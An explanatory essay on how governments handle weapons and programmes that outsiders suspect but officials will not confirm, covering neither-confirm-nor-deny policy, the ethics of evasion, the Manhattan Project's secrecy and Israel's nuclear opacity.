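# Capabilities that are widely suspected but officially unacknowledged, and how governance handles them

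## Secret, suspected and acknowledged: the basic distinctions

RAF Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, hosts a US Air Force fighter wing. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) reports that in November 2026 builders there were extending a security fence to enclose 22 aircraft shelters, each with an underground vault for American nuclear bombs. The British and US governments will neither confirm nor deny that the vaults hold any bombs, and outside analysts disagree about whether any have arrived.

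An *unacknowledged capability* is one that its owner denies or will not confirm, although outsiders have substantial evidence of it. The owner may be a state or a company, and the capability may be a nuclear arsenal, a means of intercepting phone calls, or an unreleased AI model. *Official acknowledgment* is a statement by the responsible authority that the capability exists. Leaks, press reports and even unanimous expert agreement do not count. The standard example is Israel's nuclear arsenal, on which Israeli governments maintain a policy of *amimut*, Hebrew for opacity. The historian Avner Cohen, quoted in NK News' *Calculated ambiguity and the DPRK's nuclear capability*, describes that policy as credible enough to deter and opaque enough to allow denial. Courts, inspectors and parliaments have trouble with such capabilities because their procedures often begin with an admission.

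### Four conditions

Total secrecy hides a programme's existence as well as its details. Outsiders don't suspect the programme, so they don't ask about it, and its owner needs no policy on how to answer. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By contrast, outsiders have evidence of an unacknowledged capability and ask about it, so its owner has to decide how to respond.

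Owners can also acknowledge a capability but withhold the details. In October 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked who commands US nuclear weapons based in Britain. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025), in *USA*, repeated the policy of neither confirming nor denying their presence at any location, but added that US nuclear weapons "forward-deployed in Europe" remain under US custody and control. The British government therefore acknowledges that US nuclear weapons are in Europe but declines to say where. Outsiders estimate their number and locations. inSüdthüringen's *Abschreckung gegen Russland* gives figures of about 100 bombs at six air bases in Germany, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

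A bluff is an attempt to make others believe in a capability that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects burglars and shouts down the stairs that he is bringing his rifle, although he doesn't own one.

A programme can be in more than one of these conditions at once, because governments acknowledge particular facts about it. *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* (Johns, 2025) reports that the US Air Force has told Congress it wants a new compound at Lakenheath to support "the potential stationing of specialized weapons". That comes close to acknowledging the preparations, but neither the US nor the British government will confirm or deny that nuclear weapons are stored there now.

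Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether there is anything to acknowledge. Johns presents evidence on both sides. On 17 July 2025, a C-17 transport aircraft from the Air Force's nuclear airlift unit flew from Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, the site of a nuclear weapons depot, straight to Lakenheath without crossing any other country. A similar flight followed on 23 July, and security at the base increased around those dates. But the Air Force wrote that Lakenheath lacked the physical security to protect such weapons from theft or sabotage. It scheduled the fence for completion in October 2029 and a command post, which it called necessary for the mission, for July 2031.

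Johns leaves open whether US nuclear bombs have returned to RAF Lakenheath. The analyst walberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that the bombs moved in mid-July 2025 and that the Americans deliberately moved them in plain view. The dispute is over how much weight to give a construction schedule relative to a flight path. Even if the vaults are empty, Lakenheath is not strictly a bluff, because the preparations are real and nobody in authority has claimed that bombs are there. A rival planning against the base would face the same uncertainty whether or not the vaults are empty.

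### Four stances, and which of them are lies

Whether an owner has a capability is separate from what the owner says about it. An owner asked about a capability can stay silent, neither confirm nor deny it, evade the question without denying it, or flatly deny it. Most of these responses can be classified as lies or not lies using the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which lying is making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it.

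Silence is not a lie, because the silent party states nothing, unless the silence already has an agreed meaning. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept quiet and did not raise his hand when questioned. The court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

*Neither confirm nor deny*, or NCND, is a standing policy of giving the same non-answer whether or not the capability exists. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in *Military Bases* that Britain has applied it "for decades" to nuclear weapons at any given location, and a US defence official used the same formula about Lakenheath in TWZ's *Major Indications Nuclear Bombs Are Back At USAF Air Base In England*. An official who says he will neither confirm nor deny is making a true statement, because he then does neither.

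Evasive statements are harder to classify. In 2021 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that the alliance had "no plans" to station nuclear weapons in countries that did not already have them. In 2023 Jessica Cox, then head of nuclear policy at NATO, said there was "no need to change where they are placed". The upgrades in Britain don't strictly contradict either statement, although Johns holds that they do. A plan can be made the year after an official truthfully says there is none, and governments do things they have no need to do.

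Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a *palter*. In the Encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with the ex the night before. Mary does not lie on the traditional definition, though a minority of philosophers would say that she does. It is unclear whether Stoltenberg was paltering, since he may simply have been describing the plans as they stood in 2021. Officials also mix the stances. Stone's *MoD refuses to say whether US nukes are returning to British soil* reports that in 2022 a British minister told Parliament that his ministry was "unable to comment" on US capabilities, and then also gave the NCND formula.

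A flat denial is a lie when the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it, even if nobody does. A press officer whose superiors have hidden the truth from him is not lying when he passes on their denial, though they may be deceiving people through him. Philosophers disagree about denials that everyone involved knows are false. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may only mean that it is a bad time, and may expect the visitor to understand this. Philosophers who think lying requires an intent to deceive would say the servant is not lying. Others think lying does not require this intent, and point to a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant. The witness expects nobody to believe the testimony but still seems to be lying.

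An official denial of an open secret falls somewhere between a servant's polite statement that his employer is "not at home" and a witness's false testimony. When a government denies to foreign diplomats what every foreign ministry already believes, it may be using a convention they all understand, as the servant does. When it tells its own parliament the same thing, it is closer to the witness, because members have some right to rely on its word.

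Similarly, some bluffs are lies and others are not. The homeowner lies if he claims to have a rifle but has none, at least if someone is downstairs to hear him. A state that fences empty vaults so that others will think they are full deceives without lying, because it asserts nothing, just as an unmarried woman asserts nothing by wearing a wedding ring.

### Widely known facts and common knowledge

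Officially acknowledging a capability can change a good deal in practice, even when everyone concerned already believes it exists. Game theorists' distinction between mutual and common knowledge partly explains why. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when each member knows it. It is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows, until one of them says it aloud.

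A puzzle in the same entry shows how such an announcement leads people to act. Several people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Suppose the messy diners are Ann and Beth. Each could see the other, so both already knew that somebody was messy. But Ann did not know that Beth knew it, because if Ann's own face were clean, Beth would have seen no sauce.

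After the announcement, Ann can reason that if Beth were the only messy diner, Beth would see only clean faces and wipe her own at the first ring. Beth does not move, so Ann concludes that her own face is messy too. Beth reasons the same way, and both reach for their napkins at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings. If the cook had only rung the bell, neither could have worked this out, even though both already knew what he announced.

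Rival governments in an open secret often know that the other side knows. They may still prefer to keep it from becoming common knowledge among voters, allies and hawks at home. During the Korean War, the US government detected Soviet pilots in the fighting and kept the Soviets' secret for about half a century. *Secret Wars*, a book by the political scientist Austin Carson reviewed in Lawfare, explains this by a shared wish to keep a limited war from becoming an all-out one. Public exposure invites hawkish pressure at home, and Carson told E-International Relations that leaders had seen in the First World War how such pressure, along with miscalculation, could widen a regional war.

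An official statement can therefore force rivals to respond to something they had been ignoring. In *Afshar v. Department of State*, a US appeals court wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that foreign governments can often ignore leaks, but "official acknowledgment may force a government to retaliate". Government lawyers cite this passage to defend secrecy, so they have an interest in its being true. Carson's history also supports the claim, and no lawsuit depends on it. Public accusations put pressure on the accuser too, because a government that complains and then does little shows its own weakness, as a Hudson Institute review of Carson's book points out. Some partner states also cooperate with Washington only if it can deny that they helped, which Just Security calls one of the most common reasons for non-acknowledgment.

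Acknowledgment also has legal effects, which may depend on who said a thing rather than how many people know it. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), from the privacy group EPIC, reports that a US appeals court told the CIA to respond to a request for records on drone strikes because the agency itself had acknowledged having some. In a similar case, widespread news of a partnership between Google and the National Security Agency (NSA) had no such effect, and the NSA could keep to its "Glomar response", a refusal to say whether the records exist.

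Acknowledgement also commits the speaker. On the legal scholar Charles Fried's account of assertion, which the Encyclopedia's entry on lying sets out, anyone who asserts something implicitly warrants that it is true. A minister who says that there are bombs at Lakenheath has given that warranty and can no longer treat their presence as a rumour. He will also be asked how many there are.

### Why the non-answer has to be uniform

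The owner of a capability may have good reasons not to acknowledge it officially. Withholding acknowledgement takes more discipline than one might expect, because refusing to answer a question can reveal the answer.

Suppose a state has ten sites and keeps weapons at two of them. Outsiders know that two sites have weapons but not which two, so they give each site a 20 per cent chance. Reporters ask about every site. If the state truthfully says "no" about the eight sites without weapons and declines to comment on the other two, it reveals where the weapons are without anyone leaking or lying. If it declines to comment on all ten, outsiders learn nothing and their estimate for each site stays at 20 per cent.

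Even the first truthful denial weakens secrecy. After *d* such denials, both weapons must be among the remaining 10 − *d* sites, so each of those sites has a 2/(10 − *d*) chance of holding one.

| Truthful denials | Sites without an answer | Chance that each of these holds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% |

The state could also issue the same denial for all ten sites, but two of the denials would be lies, and once somebody exposed one of them, the eight true ones would lose their value as well. NCND achieves the same effect without lying, but people living near the eight empty sites don't get the truthful reassurance the state could have given them.

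Responses also have to be uniform over time. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017) warns officials who handle freedom of information requests that if a public body answers "not held" on one occasion and NCND on the next, people may infer that it has since acquired the information. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* tells authorities to give the NCND response every time someone requests a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it. People who work on AI alignment have applied the same idea to personal honesty. The Alignment Forum's *Consistent Glomarization* gives the example of a lawyer who asks a witness whether she ever slept with a certain man in New York. If she has already said "no" about Chicago, declining to answer about New York will not help her much, because her silence now carries a meaning,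 as the juror's did in *Meza*.

Uniform refusal only prevents official answers from revealing anything; it doesn't hide physical evidence such as fences and flight paths. If satellite photographs show new vaults at two of the ten sites, outsiders will stop assigning every site a 20 per cent chance of holding bombs, however disciplined the press office is. At Lakenheath, the formula no longer prevents anyone from suspecting that bombs are there or on their way, but it still lets officials avoid acknowledgment and its consequences.

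How much the difference between suspicion and acknowledgement matters depends on how others respond to suspicion. A rival government that thinks there are probably US nuclear bombs at RAF Lakenheath might be as cautious as if Washington had announced them. It might also discount a threat that nobody will state openly, or attack before the suspected capability is ready. Inspection raises the separate questions of whether anyone can check for a weapon whose owner will not discuss it, and what inspectors could conclude if the owner refused them access.

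Somebody also has to be able to hold the owner to account. When news of the vault upgrades broke in 2022, the Green MP Caroline Lucas told Stone that the ministry was dodging accountability and keeping the public in the dark. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) has since argued that because US forces are exempt from British nuclear safety regulations, local councils will never hear of weapons at these bases and so have no duty to plan for a radiological accident there. If CND is right, nobody is obliged to tell the people with the most practical reason to know what is in the vaults, and it is not obvious who could make either government answer to them.

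## Total secrecy: the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, under General Leslie Groves. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (officially the Clinton Engineer Works) and Hanford, Washington, made enriched uranium and plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most Americans first heard of the project on 6 August 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

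In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the project in a short note that also required "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. That is harder than hiding the details, because people who pass a guarded gate can tell that there is something behind it.

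### Workers and newspapers

Groves relied mainly on *compartmentalisation*, giving each person only the information his job required. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the US National Counterintelligence Center, describes how far he took it. Engineers broke up plant blueprints so that nobody who handled one part could see what the whole was for. Contractors could not make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers didn't know what their plant produced. At the electromagnetic plant, officials gave them a plausible but inaccurate explanation. The project also used code names: Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas.

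The scientists disliked compartmentalisation. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each held half of an idea never met. Groves thought it made scientists work faster by keeping them off other people's problems. Nobody can verify Szilard's figure, but even James Franck, a physicist who conceded that the Army had to be strict, said the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

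Groves could not tell newspaper editors what to avoid without revealing something about the project. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the wartime Office of Censorship, asked all editors and broadcasters to say nothing about atomic energy, atom smashing or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief had at first feared that the request would do more harm than good, but Price's deputy persuaded the Army that nothing else would work. The Office of Censorship also advised against a complete news blackout near Oak Ridge and Hanford. At Hanford the government was evicting landowners and fighting some of them in court, and local readers would have noticed if their paper ignored it. Editors there could report the land cases as long as they didn't say what the land was for.

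### Money from Congress

Wellerstein points out that the project's leaders had more to fear from Congress than from Germany. The Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project if they had learned of it, but Congress could have cut off funding or forced a public debate. At first the War Department avoided asking Congress for money by using what it had already approved for the Army's engineers and for a vaguely named fund called "Expediting Production".

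Truman, then a senator, nearly exposed the arrangement. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in June 1943 his staff wrote to ask about a plant at Pasco, Washington, which was Hanford. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, telephoned him on 17 June. *Truman* (2005) reproduces the transcript, in which Stimson says that the plant is part of a very important secret development and that he is one of two or three men in the world who know about it, which was a considerable exaggeration. Stimson gave no evidence, and Truman cut him off without asking for any: "Whenever you say that to me, that's all I want to hear."

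The committee may have kept pursuing the matter after the point where popular accounts tend to end the story. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, recalled that the committee had at one time decided to visit Pasco and that the department had refused (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*).

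By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, too much to take quietly from other funds. On 18 February Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and the government's chief science administrator, Vannevar Bush, met the three leaders of the House of Representatives. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven legislators agreed to hide the money. According to Groves, quoted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry 2010), the War Department told the Speaker in advance where the sums would appear in the bill, and the House leaders told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question the sums.

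The secrecy worked. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, read the floor debates on the 1944 bill and found no real argument about its contents. She also found that the seven lawmakers who were briefed had little information to work with. One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before his briefing.

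The arrangement came under strain after about a year. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who often inspected military sites for waste, wrote to Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin. He threatened to fight the budget unless somebody told him more. Patterson and Groves went to see him, and Patterson reproached him for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. Patterson wrote in a memorandum to Stimson that members of Congress were growing impatient, as they could find out nothing officially about a project with 120,000 employees. He proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. In May the War Department took Engel and four colleagues around Oak Ridge for two days, and they came back satisfied that the money had been well spent.

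### Leaks, inferences and spies

Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless rather than deliberate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In 1943 they traced several sermons about the devastating energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

The worst press leak came in March 1944, when John Raper, a Cleveland Press columnist back from a holiday in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and mentioned reports of huge explosions and a rumour about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Groves blocked any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*,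 Wellerstein (2013) finds no sign that Germany or Japan used the article, and attributes much of the project's success to luck.

Outsiders could also draw inferences from missing research. American physicists began withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940. Two years later, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, searched foreign journals and found that papers on the subject had disappeared. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. Withholding papers only on a sensitive subject drew attention to it. To avoid leaving a noticeable gap, physicists would have had to keep publishing unimportant fission papers or never have published any.

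A group of Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers looked for a leak, the visitors said that any technical person could have deduced what was going on.

Moscow had learned of the bomb from a spy before Flyorov wrote. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Bush briefed Roosevelt on its report that October. The same month, John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, got a copy to Moscow, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*. The Soviet government therefore had the central idea about five months before Roosevelt demanded absolute secrecy.

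Soviet agents later infiltrated the project itself. Counterintelligence officers found some at Berkeley and Chicago and had them dismissed, but missed the most damaging ones, at Los Alamos, who included the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the project's internal history, written in 1944, which concluded that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information".

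### The planned exit

Officials began planning in 1944 for when they would have to explain the bomb. They drafted presidential press releases and hired William Laurence of the New York Times to write articles that other papers could copy. They also commissioned a technical history from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) says he knows of no other case in which a government published the history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

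Smyth wanted the *Smyth Report* (1945) to inform the public, and the Army wanted it to show what was still secret. In the preface, Smyth says that citizens can decide policy wisely only if they are informed. In the foreword, Groves warns that anyone who discloses more than the report does faces severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Groves expected that hundreds of thousands of people would soon go home and talk, and he wanted them to know that they could discuss anything in the report but should treat everything else as secret. He also asked for more names in the text, so that scientists would not give away secrets in seeking credit.

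The release rules let Smyth include only what outsiders already knew, what was fairly obvious, or what had no real bearing on producing bombs. The censors allowed basic nuclear physics but removed implosion (squeezing plutonium with explosives), the metallurgy, and much of the chemistry. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that Hanford got two paragraphs, though it had consumed about a fifth of the project's resources. The British, whose consent the Americans needed under a wartime agreement, resisted publication. Truman approved the report after both bombings, and the War Department released it on 12 August.

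Critics have disagreed about whether the report gave away too much. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it brilliantly misleading, because Smyth left out the engineering, which was the hard part of making a bomb. Pry says the report helped the Soviet Union separate isotopes. Both could be right, because a rival who reads that a method worked still has to build the plant but no longer has to wonder whether it is worth paying for.

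### Compared with an unacknowledged capability

| | Total secrecy | Unacknowledged capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows | Insiders, a few politicians and any successful spies | Insiders, plus outsiders with good evidence |
| Deterrent effect | None on a rival who suspects nothing | Possible, if rivals believe the evidence |
| Risk of preventive attack | Low while rivals suspect nothing | Higher, because rivals know what they might strike |
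| Scope for inspection | None, because nobody knows to ask | Inspectors can ask, and the owner can refuse |
| Legislative control | A few chosen leaders, who cannot consult others | Members can ask and debate, but get no confirmation |
| What a leak changes | It can reveal that the programme exists | It adds to the evidence, and the owner repeats the non-answer |

The clearest difference between a fully secret weapon and a suspected one is that the secret weapon cannot deter anyone. The Army wanted the bomb for surprise rather than deterrence. Secrecy also kept the plants safe from deliberate attack. The enemy interrupted Hanford only once, in March 1945, when a drifting Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line. A plant that a rival could identify was at risk of being bombed. Groves ordered the bombing of a German plant that had made uranium metal, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that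 Soviet intelligence knew the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands.

A capability can be totally secret from one audience and suspected but unacknowledged for another. In 1944 the average American voter knew nothing about the project, while Soviet intelligence had substantial evidence of it that the US government would not confirm to its ally. Engel was somewhere in between, because he had heard some rumours that were nearly right but no official would confirm them.

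Total secrecy also tends to be temporary. The historian Avner Cohen says in the Nuclear Museum's *Avner Cohen's Interview* that the first five nuclear powers, and later India and Pakistan, pursued the bomb in secret, tested it and then let the world know they had it. Israel did not announce that it had the bomb.

### Does it prove that large programmes can be hidden?

People often cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a government can hide an enormous programme, and some of them now propose a similar one for AI. The public record partly supports this claim about secrecy. Germany's leading physicists, interned in an English country house, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Voters and nearly all of Congress knew nothing about the project. But the Soviet Union, which would become America's main rival, knew that a bomb was feasible before the project started, and later had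 agents in the project's most secret laboratory.

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet Union did little with what it knew, but the war and the distrust of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, seem to have held its programme back more than American secrecy did. Beria suspected that the British report was disinformation, and the Germans were then advancing on Moscow. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Holloway estimates that it had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. In May its leaders asked for only 400 more. The project grew fastest after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

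The conditions were also unusual. The project had to stay hidden for about three years, in wartime, with a cooperative press and a Secretary of War whom congressional leaders trusted. Pry doubts that today's more partisan Congress could keep such a secret. Edmondson is less sure of this, since senior members of the national security committees still tend to keep what they hear to themselves. Today's special access programmes also still use the project's methods of hiding money and limiting notice to Congress. But even in wartime, Engel threatened an investigation less than six months before Hiroshima, and nobody knows whether the seven leaders could have held off their colleagues through several years of peace.

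The people running the Manhattan Project could not tell how well they had kept it secret, because they could count only the spies they caught. False confidence in that secrecy may be one reason why American scientists, generals and politicians all misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, which it tested in 1949. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* examines this misjudgment.

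## Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons

Israel is the only one of the nine states with nuclear weapons that does not say it has them. Most outside experts think it assembled its first device in 1966 or 1967, but Israeli governments still answer questions about it by saying, as they have since the mid-1960s, that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. David Danieli of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said in 2010 that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement", the Federation of American Scientists reports. When a CNN interviewer pressed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a yes or a no, he repeated the statement and added, "It's as good an answer as you're going to get", according to TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes*.

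Libnanews' *Israeli nuclear* points out that the formula does not commit Israel to staying without the bomb or to refraining from using it first. Its meaning depends on the word "introduce", which Israeli and American officials argued about in 1968 and never agreed on. Before that, Israel had protected the programme with cover stories.

### The visits to Dimona

In 1960, American diplomats flying over the Negev desert in an Israeli helicopter saw a large building site and asked what it was. Their escort, a finance ministry official named Addy Cohen, told them it was a textile factory, according to Prothom Alo's *৬০ বছর ধরে ভয়ংকর এক অস্ত্রের কথা গোপন রেখেছে ইসরায়েল*. It was the Dimona nuclear complex, which Israel had been building in secret with French help. When that story failed, officials called the site a metallurgical research installation, according to Bunk's *How Israel Deceived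 the United States About Its Nuclear Weapons Program*. In December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was a 24-megawatt reactor for peaceful purposes only. According to an embassy telegram cited in Cohen and Burr's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), one of his aides conceded to the US embassy that hiding the project had been a "stupid mistake".

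President John F. Kennedy insisted on regular visits, and American scientists toured the Dimona site from 1961 to 1969. On the first visit, its director, Manes Pratt, told them that Israel wanted experience building a nuclear facility to prepare for nuclear power later (Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* quotes their report).

The Dimona reactor was not by itself proof of a weapons program. A reactor of its kind makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, but to use the plutonium in a bomb, Israel had to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium in a chemical reprocessing plant. Israel put that plant underground and kept visiting American teams away from it. Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion in 1963, told colleagues he was afraid the Americans would discover it and expose him as a liar to their president. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, nine teams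 visited and none learned of the plant.

The Americans also didn't look very hard. They visited as guests, and their hosts cut the tours short. The team that went in July 1969 reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a "full examination", and its members partly blamed their own government for not supporting them in asking directly pertinent questions. The US ambassador asked for another visit and didn't get one. These details come from documents in *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government records declassified.

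Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israelis in January 1965 and told the US embassy he was nearly certain that Israel had started a weapons project. Robert Webber, the embassy's science attaché, was also suspicious, but such suspicions were rare in Lyndon Johnson's administration, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). On 31 December 1967 the State Department's Near East bureau was still advising that Israel had not begun a dedicated weapons programme, although Israel had by then had at least two crude devices for about seven months.

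Gerlini (2011) writes in *Bomb, Opacity, Democracy* that the visits calmed the fears of the Arab states but did nothing to stop the programme. Washington could therefore find a reassuring report useful even if the visit behind it had been superficial.

### What "introduce" means

In November 1968 Israel was buying F-4 Phantom jets from the United States, and Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to get a firmer nuclear pledge in return. He asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. Rabin said his personal view was that a state introduces them when it tests one or publicly acknowledges having one. Warnke replied that a state introduces them once it has all the physical components. Burr and Cohen (2014), who published the minutes, say that President Johnson had told Warnke to back off on this question. In the letters that concluded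 the sale, each government reserved its own interpretation.

Under Rabin's definition, Israel could stockpile a hundred bombs without breaking its pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons, as long as it neither tested them nor talked about them. Warnke's definition is stricter, and Israel would break the pledge just by having all the parts for a bomb, even if it stored them separately. Rabin's definition also makes official acknowledgment a breach of the pledge, so an Israeli leader who confirmed the weapons would be admitting that Israel had introduced them.

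Warnke stayed on for a while under President Richard Nixon, and in February 1969 he urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel to stop. Officials across the government agreed that Israel should halt the programme and sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. But the State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted to make demands from the start and was readier to hold back the Phantoms. On 14 July Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

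Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, told the president in a memorandum of 19 July that the Israelis were more likely than almost anyone else to use nuclear weapons, because their survival was threatened (History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*). He also wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", since it might push the Soviet Union into giving the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. Ideally, Washington would halt Israeli possession, but it could settle for keeping possession from becoming an established international fact.

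The minimum was also much easier to get. Cancelling the Phantom sale would have been politically disastrous for Nixon at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, and he refused to use the jets as leverage. On 29 July Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department questioned Rabin about the pledge, the NPT and Israel's missiles. Rabin gave no answers and later proposed leaving the subject to Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir, who was due in September.

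### The understanding of September 1969

Nixon and Meir talked alone on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has surfaced in either country's national archives. Historians infer from what officials later wrote and did that Israel agreed not to test its weapons, declare them or let them become visible, and that in return the United States agreed to stop pressing it about them. American officials also had to infer some of what had been agreed. In December, Harold Saunders, who worked for Kissinger, suggested in a memo that the three or four people responsible for carrying out the President's wishes be told what they were, and Kissinger wrote on it that he had never seen the minutes.

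Rabin replied in October that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the NPT after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. Richardson had wanted a promise that Israel would not *possess* nuclear weapons, but Kissinger was content with a private assurance that it was a non-nuclear-weapon state. He told Nixon that this would give the administration something to cite for the record and a rationale for "standing down". The assurance was weak because the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Israel could call itself a non-nuclear-weapon state whatever it had built.

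In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House also ended the Dimona visits, apparently without telling the people who arranged them. In June a State Department desk officer was still trying to schedule the next one.

Gerlini thinks historians make too much of the 1969 meeting between Nixon and Meir, because Israel already had the bomb and the Americans were already overlooking it. He is probably right that the meeting had little effect on the weapons, but it had more effect on what American officials could say about them. Those officials had been asking Israel about the weapons and getting misleading answers, and after the meeting they helped Israel avoid such questions.

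### What keeps the policy going

Because Rabin tied "introduction" to a test or an announcement, Israel has had to avoid both. It has never declared a test, but many experts suspect that it secretly exploded a device in the atmosphere in 1979, which Israel denies. Ta Nea's *Το Ισραήλ διαθέτει επίσης πρόγραμμα πυρηνικών όπλων* (2025) notes that Israel has ratified the 1963 treaty banning such tests, so admitting to one would also mean admitting a treaty violation.

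In Israel, a military censor suppresses public discussion of the weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission's archives are sealed. Some of the history may never have been archived. Shalheveth Freier, who headed the commission during the 1973 war, told Avner Cohen that when the fighting began, he ordered his staff to stop communicating with anyone in writing. Cohen recounts this on the National Security Archive's website.

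Israeli journalists get around the censor by attributing widely known information to foreign sources, with phrases such as "according to foreign publications". They now use the phrase even when they don't need to. Kikar HaShabbat's *נתניהו חשף שביקר היום בכור בדימונה*, a news report from July 2026, applies it to the Dimona reactor itself, which Israel has openly acknowledged since 1960.

The United States also avoids confirming that Israel has nuclear weapons. Cohen calls *amimut* a joint policy of the two countries, and says that Washington declassifies almost nothing that would imply it *knows* about the weapons, though a 1974 intelligence estimate was an exception. In the 1968 talks, Warnke told Rabin that the Americans had learned some facts about the programme that shocked them. Rabin asked what they were, and Warnke's answer is still classified more than fifty years later. When a congressman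 asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew, the CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced weapons. State Department officials wanted to say less, because they feared that a statement from them, if leaked, "would have the effect of fact". TRT World, citing the New Yorker, adds that four presidents, starting with Bill Clinton, have signed letters that Israel reads as a promise not to discuss its arsenal in public.

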